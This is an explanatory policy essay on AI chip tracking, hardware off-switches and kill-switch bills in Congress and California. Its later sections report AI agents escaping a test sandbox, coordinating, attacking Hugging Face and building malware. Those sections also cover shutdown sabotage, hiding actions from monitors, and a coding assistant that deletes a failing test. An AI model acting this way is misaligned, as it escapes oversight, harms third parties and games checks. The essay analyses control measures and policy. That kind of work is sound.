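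In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a definition under which "periodic on-site audits" count as a mechanism. A company that used only audits would not have to put anything new in its chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random, so smugglers could prepare for them. The requirement would take effect up to a year after the bill became law, a longer deadline than in the 2025 version.

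Supporters and critics disagree about who would choose the mechanism. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies could decide, while Rehman says the Commerce Department would. Rehman's reading seems closer to the quoted text, under which the Commerce Secretary must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" as far as practicable. The Secretary could still leave the choice to companies, so the law might lead to audits alone or to a signed reply from every exported chip.

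The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, recalls that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

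Foster's account is more believable because Nvidia had already developed a way to locate its chips by December 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* describes optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must now join Nvidia's tracking system to become official partners. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a customer who controls such software can disable or remove it. The tool is therefore evidence that Nvidia can locate the chips of cooperative customers, which is much easier than locating a smuggler's.

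The bill gained support in November 2026 for reasons that had little to do with its technical details. Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He lost his job and got it back 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Cotton urged Congress to pass the bill and that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, called for "ironclad" legislation on AI technology in the annual defence bill.

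Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers circulated revised text from the Chip Security Act and three other chip bills for inclusion in the defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip restrictions on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Congress had still not settled the matter that day. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Those might not include location checks, since some of the proposals instead concern chipmaking equipment or congressional oversight of exports.

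### Does a signed reply let anyone in?

A simple location check doesn't let the server running it read the customer's data, change the chip's software or tell the chip to stop. The server only sends a number and receives a signature. Someone who took over the server could ask chips for their locations and record false results, which might get an honest customer into trouble, but they couldn't use the check itself to steal an AI model or shut down a hospital scanner. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security.

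That depends on keeping the program small. Any software that accepts messages from outside adds to the attack surface, and monitoring tools tend to gain functions over time. In October 2026 Lava disclosed a serious flaw in DCGM Exporter, a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool, that let an attacker without a password crash the monitoring. The Vanguard USA also reports that Lava found more than 12,000 chips, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet. The pages showed exact model names and device identifiers.

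The DCGM Exporter flaw is a fair warning about what can go wrong when a location check collects more than it needs, even though DCGM Exporter is not a location check and the flaw affected only the monitoring, not the chips' ability to compute. A program that only signs a number would reveal little to an outsider, but one that also reported faults, workloads and software versions would help a spy work out what the customer was doing and might help a hacker choose a target.

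Connecting a chip to the landmark can also create a security risk. Some data centres have no internet connection, to keep hackers out. A law that forced them to open one would create an entry point even if the location program had no flaws. The CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these data centres, which would avoid the problem if the Commerce Department accepted them.

If the manufacturer adds the check through its existing update channel, the signing key for updates remains more dangerous to steal than the location key, which only lets a chip prove its identity. The check therefore adds little to the risk customers already accept from Nvidia. It would add considerably more if a government agency gained the power to install or change the location software.

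The record of chip locations would also need protection. Foreign spies who stole it could learn which companies were building large AI data centres, and smugglers could learn which missing chips investigators had noticed. Such a theft is plausible, given that the FBI failed to protect its own surveillance records. But a chip's rough location is much less sensitive than a customer's data or the contents of phone calls. The record could also be fairly coarse, because enforcement often requires knowing only which country a chip is in.

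Some buyers may object to the surveillance even if it is secure. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (2025) that many would be "rightly" uncomfortable with it. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) makes a location check sound more welcome than it is by comparing it to Apple's Find My, which shows people where their own devices are. A location check would give that information to someone other than the owner. The CAIS Action Fund replies that better verification would let Washington approve more exports. Many customers might care more about that than about a rough record of where their chips are, although a location requirement would not guarantee them a licence.

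### From locating chips to disabling them

If a location check shows that 3,000 chips have disappeared from a data centre in Malaysia, the manufacturer can refuse to sell to that customer again, and the Commerce Department can blacklist the company, as it did with Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. Neither step stops the missing chips from working in China, so officials would have an obvious reason to ask for a way to turn them off.

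Some advocates of location checks already treat the ability to disable chips as a next step. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook recommends location verification for oversight and, for enforcement, offline licensing, under which a chip needs regularly renewed permission to run. IAPS suggested that regulators could later lock or slow down chips in the wrong place. Rajaraman and colleagues combine location checks and licensing in one design, where a chip can compute only while it has a short-term permission from its last successful check. Cutting the radio link eventually halts the chip, so jamming the signal might stop an honest customer's work.

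Location checks would make an off-switch somewhat easier to build, because each chip would already have an identifying key, and someone would already be running the servers and recording where every chip belonged. But a chip that only responds to location queries would still lack the hardest part, a mechanism that stops it from working when its response is wrong. A manufacturer might be able to add that mechanism through a firmware update, but it could try that today without location checks.

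The political effect could be larger. Once the law required every exported chip to report its location, a proposal to disable any that failed to do so might look like a modest amendment. The House committee's version would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On the other hand, if location checks helped investigators break up the largest smuggling rings, there would be fewer smuggled chips to disable and a weaker case for building a kill switch.

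Supporters of the bill point to a clause meant to rule out this kind of expansion. As the CAIS Action Fund quotes it, the clause bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places. The group says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the quoted text only keeps the bill from requiring them. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later Congress could require one.

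The clause would give buyers a useful argument against officials who tried to stretch the law, but it can't bind future lawmakers. Customers who worry about that have good reason to prefer audits, which add nothing to the chip that a later law could build on. Relying on audits would weaken enforcement, though, since in CSET's simulation they never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did.

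## Could AI chips carry an off-switch that attackers cannot use?

Offline licensing could stop smuggled chips from working, which a location check can't do. The owner of a chip would regularly need a new licence, a small signed file that lets the chip do a limited amount of work. If officials refused to issue another, the chip would stop once it had used up its last licence.

The chip would stop working if it didn't receive new licences, so nobody would have to send it an "off" command. A smuggler could block such a command by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but that would also block the licences and so stop the chip. But honest customers' chips would also stop if their licences failed to arrive.

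Two American think tanks, RAND and CNAS, proposed such licences in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* suggested putting a security module in every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block any chip that lacked current firmware or, where required, a current licence. CNAS argued that this needed no back door, and estimated that leading firms could develop it in 18 months to four years. Under RAND's version, as Castro explains in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Nvidia or the US government could withhold further licences if, for example, Nvidia sold 10,000 chips to an Indian company that passed them on to a Chinese firm. RAND also proposed a milder measure, "fixed set", which would limit how fast a chip could exchange data with chips outside an approved group.

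Companies already use licences to unlock hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of security, AI and policy researchers, mentions Intel On Demand, which sells customers access to extra functions of a chip. But Intel can sue a customer who bypasses the licence, while a smuggler in Shenzhen has less to fear from American courts.

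### Licences checked by firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version simple enough to install on existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip would work as follows:

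1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version is not too old.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence that names this chip and has a higher serial number than any it has used before.
3. It checks the regulator's signature with a public key contained in the firmware.
4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
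5. The chip counts the cycles it uses. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops until it has another valid licence.

This design needs three security features. Firmware verification stops the owner from loading altered firmware that skips the licence check. Rollback protection stops them from reinstalling genuine firmware released before licensing. Secure memory holds the record of used licences, so that the owner can't erase it and reuse a licence. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documents that its H100 chip has all three features, and thought a fairly robust version of the design might take six months to develop.

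Petrie was less sure that there would be enough secure memory. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, and it can blow each one only once. With 100 spare fuses and one fuse per licence, a chip could use one licence every 18 days for five years. It would also lose the rest of its allowance whenever somebody switched it off, so each restart would use up another licence. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead request permission with a fresh random number each time it starts, which needs no record but makes the system more complicated.

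The firmware design gives little protection against someone who tampers with the hardware. A single flawed version could also defeat it, because a chip that never installed a later version could keep running the flawed one indefinitely. Petrie compares the programming work to the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some gaming cards in 2021. The precedent is discouraging, because within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on some of them. A firmware update would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled into China, whose owners have no reason to install it.

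### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the licence check from the firmware into the chip's circuits and placing thousands of copies of it across the chip. Each copy, called a "security block", would control a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers up, every block has an allowance of zero and its job stays switched off. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number. The block then checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation.

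An old licence will not work because it was issued for a different nonce. The block also contains no secret, so an attacker who examined it under a microscope would find nothing that helps to forge a licence. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

Computer security usually favours attackers, who need to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this. An attacker might disturb the power supply so that a block skips its check, or rewire the block with a focused ion beam, but would have to repeat the attack across the chip without breaking anything essential. If an attacker could rewire one block safely 99.9% of the time, the chance of safely rewiring all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

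That calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they are all copies of one circuit, a logical flaw in it might let one trick open every block. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs, including one without cryptography. In that design, the authority and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After five years, the owner would have seen up to half of the secret. Petrie estimates that guessing the unseen bits in a licence would then take about a year, at one guess a second.

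This estimate looks too optimistic if the block picks 50 new bits after each failed guess. The owner would already know about half of them and guess half of the others correctly, so each bit would have a 3/4 chance of being right. All 50 would be right about once in 1.8 million attempts, which would take about 20 days. A longer licence would fix this particular weakness.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an independent assessment, Ansari (2026) doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against glitches and against attacks that measure the block's power consumption. Power measurements matter less for the main design, which holds no secret, but glitch protection does take space. Even if each block were ten times as large, the blocks would together occupy only about 5% of an H100, or 0.5% if there were 1,000 of them. Time is the more serious obstacle. Ansari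 considers hardware off-switches technically plausible but finds no working prototype, and cites an estimate that new chips would need another four years after development to become widespread.

| Attack | Licences checked by firmware | Blocks built into the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a licence | Fails if the record of used licences is secure | Fails, because each licence fits one random number |
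| Saving up licences | Works unless the regulator checks that the chip has used earlier ones | Harder, because the allowance vanishes when the power goes off |
| Loading old or altered firmware | Fails unless a signed version has a flaw | Doesn't affect the check |
| Tampering with the hardware | May work with expensive equipment | Requires thousands of successful edits or glitches |
| Stealing the licensing key | Works | Works |
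| Destroying the licensing key or blocking licences | Chips stop | Chips stop |

The embedded design is much stronger against an owner who attacks the chip. It adds no protection for the licensing authority, because one stolen key is enough to sign licences for all 10,000 blocks.

### Keys that unlock chips

An owner who defeats the switch wants to keep their own chips running. Honest customers lose nothing directly, but the switch becomes useless, and officials may have approved exports that they would have refused without it. An outsider who attacks the licensing system may instead want to stop other people's chips, and could shut down whole fleets.

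An attacker who steals the licensing key can issue licences that turn chips on, but cannot use the key to turn chips off because the system has no "off" command. To stop a fleet of chips, an attacker would have to destroy the keys, block the licences or get inside the licensing authority and make it refuse certain customers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that malicious actors might target a central body with this much control to disrupt legitimate AI work.

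Companies do lose signing keys. In February 2022 the gang Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and published two of the company's software-signing certificates with their private keys. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to disguise malware. The gang also demanded that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining, so hackers have already attacked a chipmaker partly to unlock its products.

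In 2023 another gang broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer manufacturer, and published firmware signing keys for 57 products and keys for 116 products that use Boot Guard, Intel's check on the software that starts a computer. Fuses inside each computer permanently hold a fingerprint of the matching public key, so MSI couldn't replace the stolen Boot Guard keys on machines it had already sold.

Petrie's security blocks would have the same problem. Building the public key into the circuit prevents anyone from changing it, but if a thief copies the private key, each existing chip will accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip works. A replaceable public key would solve this, but someone who gained the power to replace it could lock out every owner. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, which limits the damage from one theft but leaves the authority with more keys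 to guard.

The breaches at Nvidia and MSI are only moderate evidence about how well a licensing authority would protect its keys, because it would presumably keep them in hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key. But an intruder who controls the computer connected to a module may be able to make it sign any message.

The embedded design resists tampering better than the firmware one, but it makes this risk harder to avoid because the key that signs its licences must be in constant use. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Firmware licences don't depend on a fresh random number, so a regulator could sign several months' worth in a vault and then take the key offline.

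### When licences stop arriving

A chip that receives no licence has no way to detect the cause. The licensing authority may have refused one, a cable may have broken, or hackers may have knocked out the licensing service. If the chip keeps running without a licence, a smuggler can evade the switch by disconnecting the chip from the network. If it stops, a fault at the authority shuts down every customer's chips. Better cryptography can't remove this dilemma, because there is no signature to check when no message arrives.

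Longer licences would give the authority more time to repair a fault. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. But every extra day also helps smugglers. If licences last 30 days and owners renew them at different times, half of the chips will still be running 15 days after the authority stops issuing licences. That delay might be acceptable for smuggled chips, which are useful to their owners only over many months, but it would be too long for the emergency Petrie also considers, in which a laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI produces dangerous systems.

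In the embedded design, every block starts again from zero after a power cut, so a long licence wouldn't help. A data centre that lost both its power and its internet connection could not restart, even if its licences had weeks left before the outage. The firmware design handles this better because a chip can store several unused licences.

Disabled chips would start again once licences arrived, whereas staff had to repair many computers by hand after the CrowdStrike update. But if every copy of the licensing key were destroyed, the chips would be disabled permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, which makes it harder to destroy but gives thieves more places to look for it.

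Requiring several organisations to sign each licence is a more promising remedy. Suppose three governments each have a key and a licence needs two signatures, just as the chemical plant acts only when two of its three sensors agree. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and each government's service has a 1% chance of being down at a given moment, theft and outages are both far less likely to defeat this system than one with a single signer. Requiring all three signatures would raise the chance of an outage to about 3%.

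The benefit shrinks if the three governments use the same software, because one flaw could then affect all of them. They could also disagree about who should get licences, and two of them could shut down chips belonging to the third. Ansari notes that people have proposed sharing control among countries but that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Chips without a valid licence could also slow down instead of stopping. Under RAND's proposal, as Ansari describes it, they would drop to 1% of their normal performance, so a smuggler's 10,000 chips would do the work of about 100. An honest company could save its work and keep a few essential functions going, but a calculation that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly 17 minutes. A 50% limit would be much easier on customers, but it would leave the smuggler with the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Slowing chips down therefore helps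 mainly where customers need only a little computing to stay safe.

Faults inside the chips would cause stoppages too. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would have a billion blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly stopping on a given day, about one chip a day would fail, and an interruption on one chip can disrupt a training run across thousands. Petrie thinks chipmakers can control this risk with the methods they use for other circuits.

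Some protections against tampering would make false alarms more damaging. O'Gara and colleagues list ways for a chip to destroy itself when sensors detect an intruder, including blowing fuses, releasing acid and igniting a thin explosive-like layer called nanothermite. An attacker who could fool the sensors could ruin chips that a temporary shutdown would have left intact.

The number of customers at risk depends on which chips carry the switch. Nvidia points to medical scanners and air-traffic radar, but CNAS and O'Gara's group would mainly target the chips in large AI data centres. Those chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Exempting chips inside scanners would remove much of the direct danger to patients, but it wouldn't help a hospital whose software runs in a data centre that loses its licences.

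### Nvidia and the Chinese regulator

China has accused Nvidia of already building a remote shutdown function into its chips. In April 2025, Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. After Nvidia announced in July that sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely.

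According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator did not name the experts. It may have been thinking of arguments like CNAS's that current chips already have much of what on-chip controls need. But the features CNAS meant, such as firmware verification, are only components that someone could use to build an off-switch. The accusation also followed an American bill on tracking chips, so Chinese officials had reason to worry about future products even without evidence against the H20.

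NVIDIA replied in August with the statement against backdoors and kill switches, written by its chief security officer, David Reber. He argued that governments and companies were right to work together to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, and that a kill switch would deliberately create a new flaw. He also said good security uses many layers, so that no single weakness can shut down a system.

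Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake. It could hardly sell chips in China if there was any doubt about whether they had a kill switch, and a US law requiring one would have threatened those sales again. However, Petrie suggests that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out. Nvidia's arguments could still be right, but its financial interest is a good reason to check them independently.

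Reber's objection to single points of failure applies to the licensing authority, at least if only one organisation signs licences. It is much less convincing for the chip itself, because Petrie's embedded design uses thousands of separate locks. Reber was also objecting to switches that work "without user knowledge and consent". Owners would know about offline licensing, since they would pass on the requests themselves, but they could not opt out and keep using their chips.

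### Is it the Clipper chip again?

NVIDIA's statement presents the Clipper chip as a warning against kill switches. The danger of central keys does apply to AI chips. A licensing key would probably be even more exposed than Clipper's keys, which the two government agencies holding them needed to retrieve only for a lawful wiretap.

Reber writes that researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, but Blaze's attacks only let users escape wiretapping. They are therefore a better warning about owners evading an off-switch than about attackers using it. Even that comparison is imperfect, because users could forge Clipper's short checksum by trial and error, which is not realistic with a modern digital signature.

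The biggest difference is that an off-switch doesn't need to reveal any data. Unlike a stolen Clipper key, a stolen licensing key doesn't expose what the chips have computed, though a shutdown can still do severe harm while it lasts.

The embedded design opens a small channel out of the chip. Petrie estimates that the nonces take up about 10 kB per chip in each round of licences, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and two rounds a day would send out about 2 GB of random numbers daily. Encrypted data looks just as random, so a manufacturer or spy who had sabotaged the circuits might hide secrets among the nonces. The attack on Juniper's firewalls relied on random numbers that the devices sent openly. Hiding data in the nonces would be harder for ordinary malware, because if it replaced them with stolen data, the returned licences wouldn't match the chip's original nonces and the chip would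 stop.

An off-switch in AI chips would also face distrust abroad. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with governments' consent but cannot switch them off remotely. A licensing authority could do that to data centres, and a foreign customer would have to trust it for the whole life of the chips.

CNAS proposes giving chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they build in the required security features, much as Washington offered export permission for Clipper. Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace than Clipper, which customers could replace with cheap software, so the bargain might work better this time, at least until Chinese manufacturers catch up. But Chinese buyers would also have to accept it, and their government summoned Nvidia over a switch that no law required and nobody had shown to exist.

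## Would a mandated kill switch for AI services make them safer?

A company can stop an AI service that runs on its own computers far more easily than a government can stop a chip that has left the country. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. When someone sends a question to a hosted model, the company's computers use the weights to calculate an answer, a process called inference. The user receives the answer but never the weights, so they can't keep running the model after the company shuts down the service.

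The same is usually true of AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out long tasks without supervision. An agent sends the model a description of the situation, receives an instruction such as "run this command", carries it out and sends back the result, and may repeat this thousands of times. Each new step requires a reply from the model, so the company can normally halt an agent by refusing to answer, even if the agent has broken into a computer on another continent.

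Recent proposals for AI kill switches mostly concern hosted models of this kind. Some would only require companies to be able to shut down their models, while others would also let a government order a shutdown, which is much more controversial.

### Where someone could intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible AI kill switches by level, from the hardware up to the software. The person or company with technical control at a given level isn't necessarily the model's developer. Each level allows both narrow and broad actions, as these examples show:

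| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who could usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands | The data centre's operator |
| Data centre | Cut power to one group of machines | Cut power to the building | The data centre's operator |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | Internet and cloud companies, or the victim of an attack |
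| Model | Disable one capability | Stop all inference | The company running the model |
| User account | Suspend one customer | Suspend every customer | The company selling the service |

Off-switches inside chips would add another option at the lowest level, but an operator who wants to stop a chip can already unplug it.

The best action is usually the narrowest one that works, since it interrupts the fewest people. Suspending one account may be enough to stop a criminal customer. But Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge could take several broader measures and more coordination.

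Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the incident was coming from and which measure would stop it with the least disruption. They would also need to know who controlled that measure, how to reach them and how to check that it had worked. A law can specify in advance who must respond to officials, but someone still has to trace the attack.

### Copies that nobody can recall

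Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The developer of such an "open-weight" model never receives users' requests, so it can't refuse them. It can remove the file from its own website, but not from the computers of people who already have it. A developer whose weights are stolen has the same problem.

*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) summarises an interview in which Lieu said that his AI Kill Switch Act, as currently written, would not affect open-weight models because "once they release them onto the internet, people just take them". But the bill's text does not explicitly exempt these models. A cloud company that earned enough from selling access to a large open-weight model would seem to need a way to stop its own copy. Stopping that copy might interrupt most ordinary users, but a criminal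 could run another one elsewhere.

Criminals could therefore avoid a kill switch much as they could have avoided the Clipper chip. The switch would still cover the most capable models while they were available only as hosted services. The same interview summary describes Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as quickly catching up with American ones. If open models were a year behind, a switch would give about a year of control over each new dangerous ability. Even temporary control might be useful, because software companies could spend that year fixing flaws the ability could exploit.

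### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers. OpenAI was running an internal test that prompted the agents to exploit security flaws. They escaped the test's sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

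Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill three days later. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that they cited the attack as an example of the danger.

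The attack is a weak argument for a kill switch. OpenAI could stop its agents, but for a week after the attack it did not know that they were responsible. A law that requires only a kill switch is like one that requires a chemical plant to have an emergency valve but not the sensor that triggers it. An automatic stop might have worked better. For example, OpenAI could have set the test to halt as soon as an agent contacted a computer outside the sandbox, although agents that got past the isolation might have bypassed the stop too.

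Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models, Mythos 5, had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Switching off Mythos 5 would not have removed the package, because ordinary malware doesn't need a model to keep running.

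Being able to stop a model still matters once somebody discovers the problem. If OpenAI had been unable to contain its agents on 20 July, the agents could have gone on to attack others. But OpenAI evidently had some way of containing them before any law required one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of homeland security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to:

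- stop inference
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The secretary would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

A separate part of the bill would let the secretary order a shutdown. Once a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order "proportionate" action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The definition also includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

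A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court, but neither the request nor the petition would automatically suspend the order.

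Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the maximum fine, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue after 25 days of defiance. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which might worry a company of that size more than the fine.

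The definition of "loss of control" is very broad, covering any system that pursues, outside structured testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It sets no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it might include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. The requirement of proportionate action should prevent a shutdown over something so minor, but officials would have a lot of discretion. However, the secretary could act only after an incident, even if there was strong evidence that a much worse one was about to happen.

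The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside "structured testing" and systems offered to third parties. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The secretary could also revise each year which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill gives no similar power over the definition of an incident.

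There is a good reason to exempt testing: researchers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and they might do so less if they had to report every success. If the exemption ended as soon as a system reached an outside computer, it would protect their work, and an attack like the one on Hugging Face would still have to be reported.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before this Congress ends, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That falls short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and President Trump has dismissed the calls for AI regulation.

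### Other bills in Congress

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

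Paul's question is a good one to ask of any broad mandate. The House bill's thresholds would exclude doctors and small software companies. But the bill also covers companies that run a system incorporating a large model, so it could apply to a medical software company with enough revenue from such a product. That company may be able to switch off its own product but not the underlying model.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, mainly covers audits and risk assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power would apply to models still in development, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover.

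### California's second attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful AI models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026), this applied only to models that the companies directly controlled, so it did not require anyone to recall downloaded copies.

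OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face opposed the bill (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*). Critics worried that it would harm open-source AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, citing the danger to innovation and the possibility that smaller models, which the bill exempted, could also be dangerous. A report he commissioned after the veto did not mention a kill switch.

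Newsom returned to the idea after the Hugging Face attack. In an executive order signed on 18 September 2026, he asked state agencies and outside experts to consider a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that it works. He also asked them to consider counting loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" as critical safety incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The order did not itself require any company to install a switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

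The resulting recommendations, which the state published in November, go further than SB 1047. Developers would have to prepare ways to halt training, disable agents and restrict access, in coordination with cloud companies. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly. The developer would have the first responsibility for containing a problem, and the state would intervene only if the risk was grave and the developer could not or would not act, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The officials and experts behind the plan acknowledged that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

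To issue an order, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. The House bill has no comparable rule on when an order must end.

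The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Faster reports would help with an ongoing attack, but they would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the day after the discovery.

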